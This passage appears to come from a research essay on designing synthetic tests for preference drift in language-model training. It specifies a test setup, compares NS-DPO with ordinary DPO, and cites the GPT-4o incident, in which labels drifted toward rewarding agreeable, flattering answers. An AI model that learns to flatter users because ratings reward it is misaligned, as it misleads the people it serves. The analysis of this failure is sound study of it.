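- **Data:** 15,000 pairs of answers with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- **Size:** from 0.8 to 0.5.
- **Timing:** a steady fall between steps 30 and 60, with labels available 10 steps late.
- **Seed:** one number that fixes the random order of the pairs.

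Setting only the label delay to zero would show how much of a method's regret comes from waiting for labels. Changing only the first line, so that the harmlessness standard moves but the weight doesn't, would show whether the method can distinguish a change in the standard from a change in the weight. OpenAI couldn't run that kind of comparison on the users who had already rated its model, although it could have retrained the model with one signal removed.

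Liu and Borovica-Gajic also list four patterns over time: a constant rate, a repeating cycle, a trend, and a long tail in which unusual events are spread thinly. The relabelling tests discussed earlier mostly use a sudden switch or a trend. Adding cycles would be useful because a method that deletes old data has to relearn the same target each time it returns.

Synthetic tests can base their changes on real records. The database specification can start from a summary of actual use, without replaying the original queries. Similarly, a language-model researcher could use dated votes to set the speed of a simulated change, and a developer's release process to set its delays. The result would still be artificial, but its pace would be based on evidence. Liu and Borovica-Gajic distinguish their kind of drift, in data and queries, from drift in the relation between inputs and correct labels. A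 trade-off test needs both kinds, so it would have to add a rule for how judgments change.

The GPT-4o incident suggests a case that current relabelling tests lack, in which the true target stays fixed while the labels begin to favour agreeable answers. The model should then keep its original ranking. In the earlier calculation, NS-DPO reversed its ranking after 13 new labels and ordinary DPO after 51. The faster reversal is better tracking when the new labels are right, but if they come from users who have started rewarding flattery, NS-DPO goes wrong 38 labels sooner.
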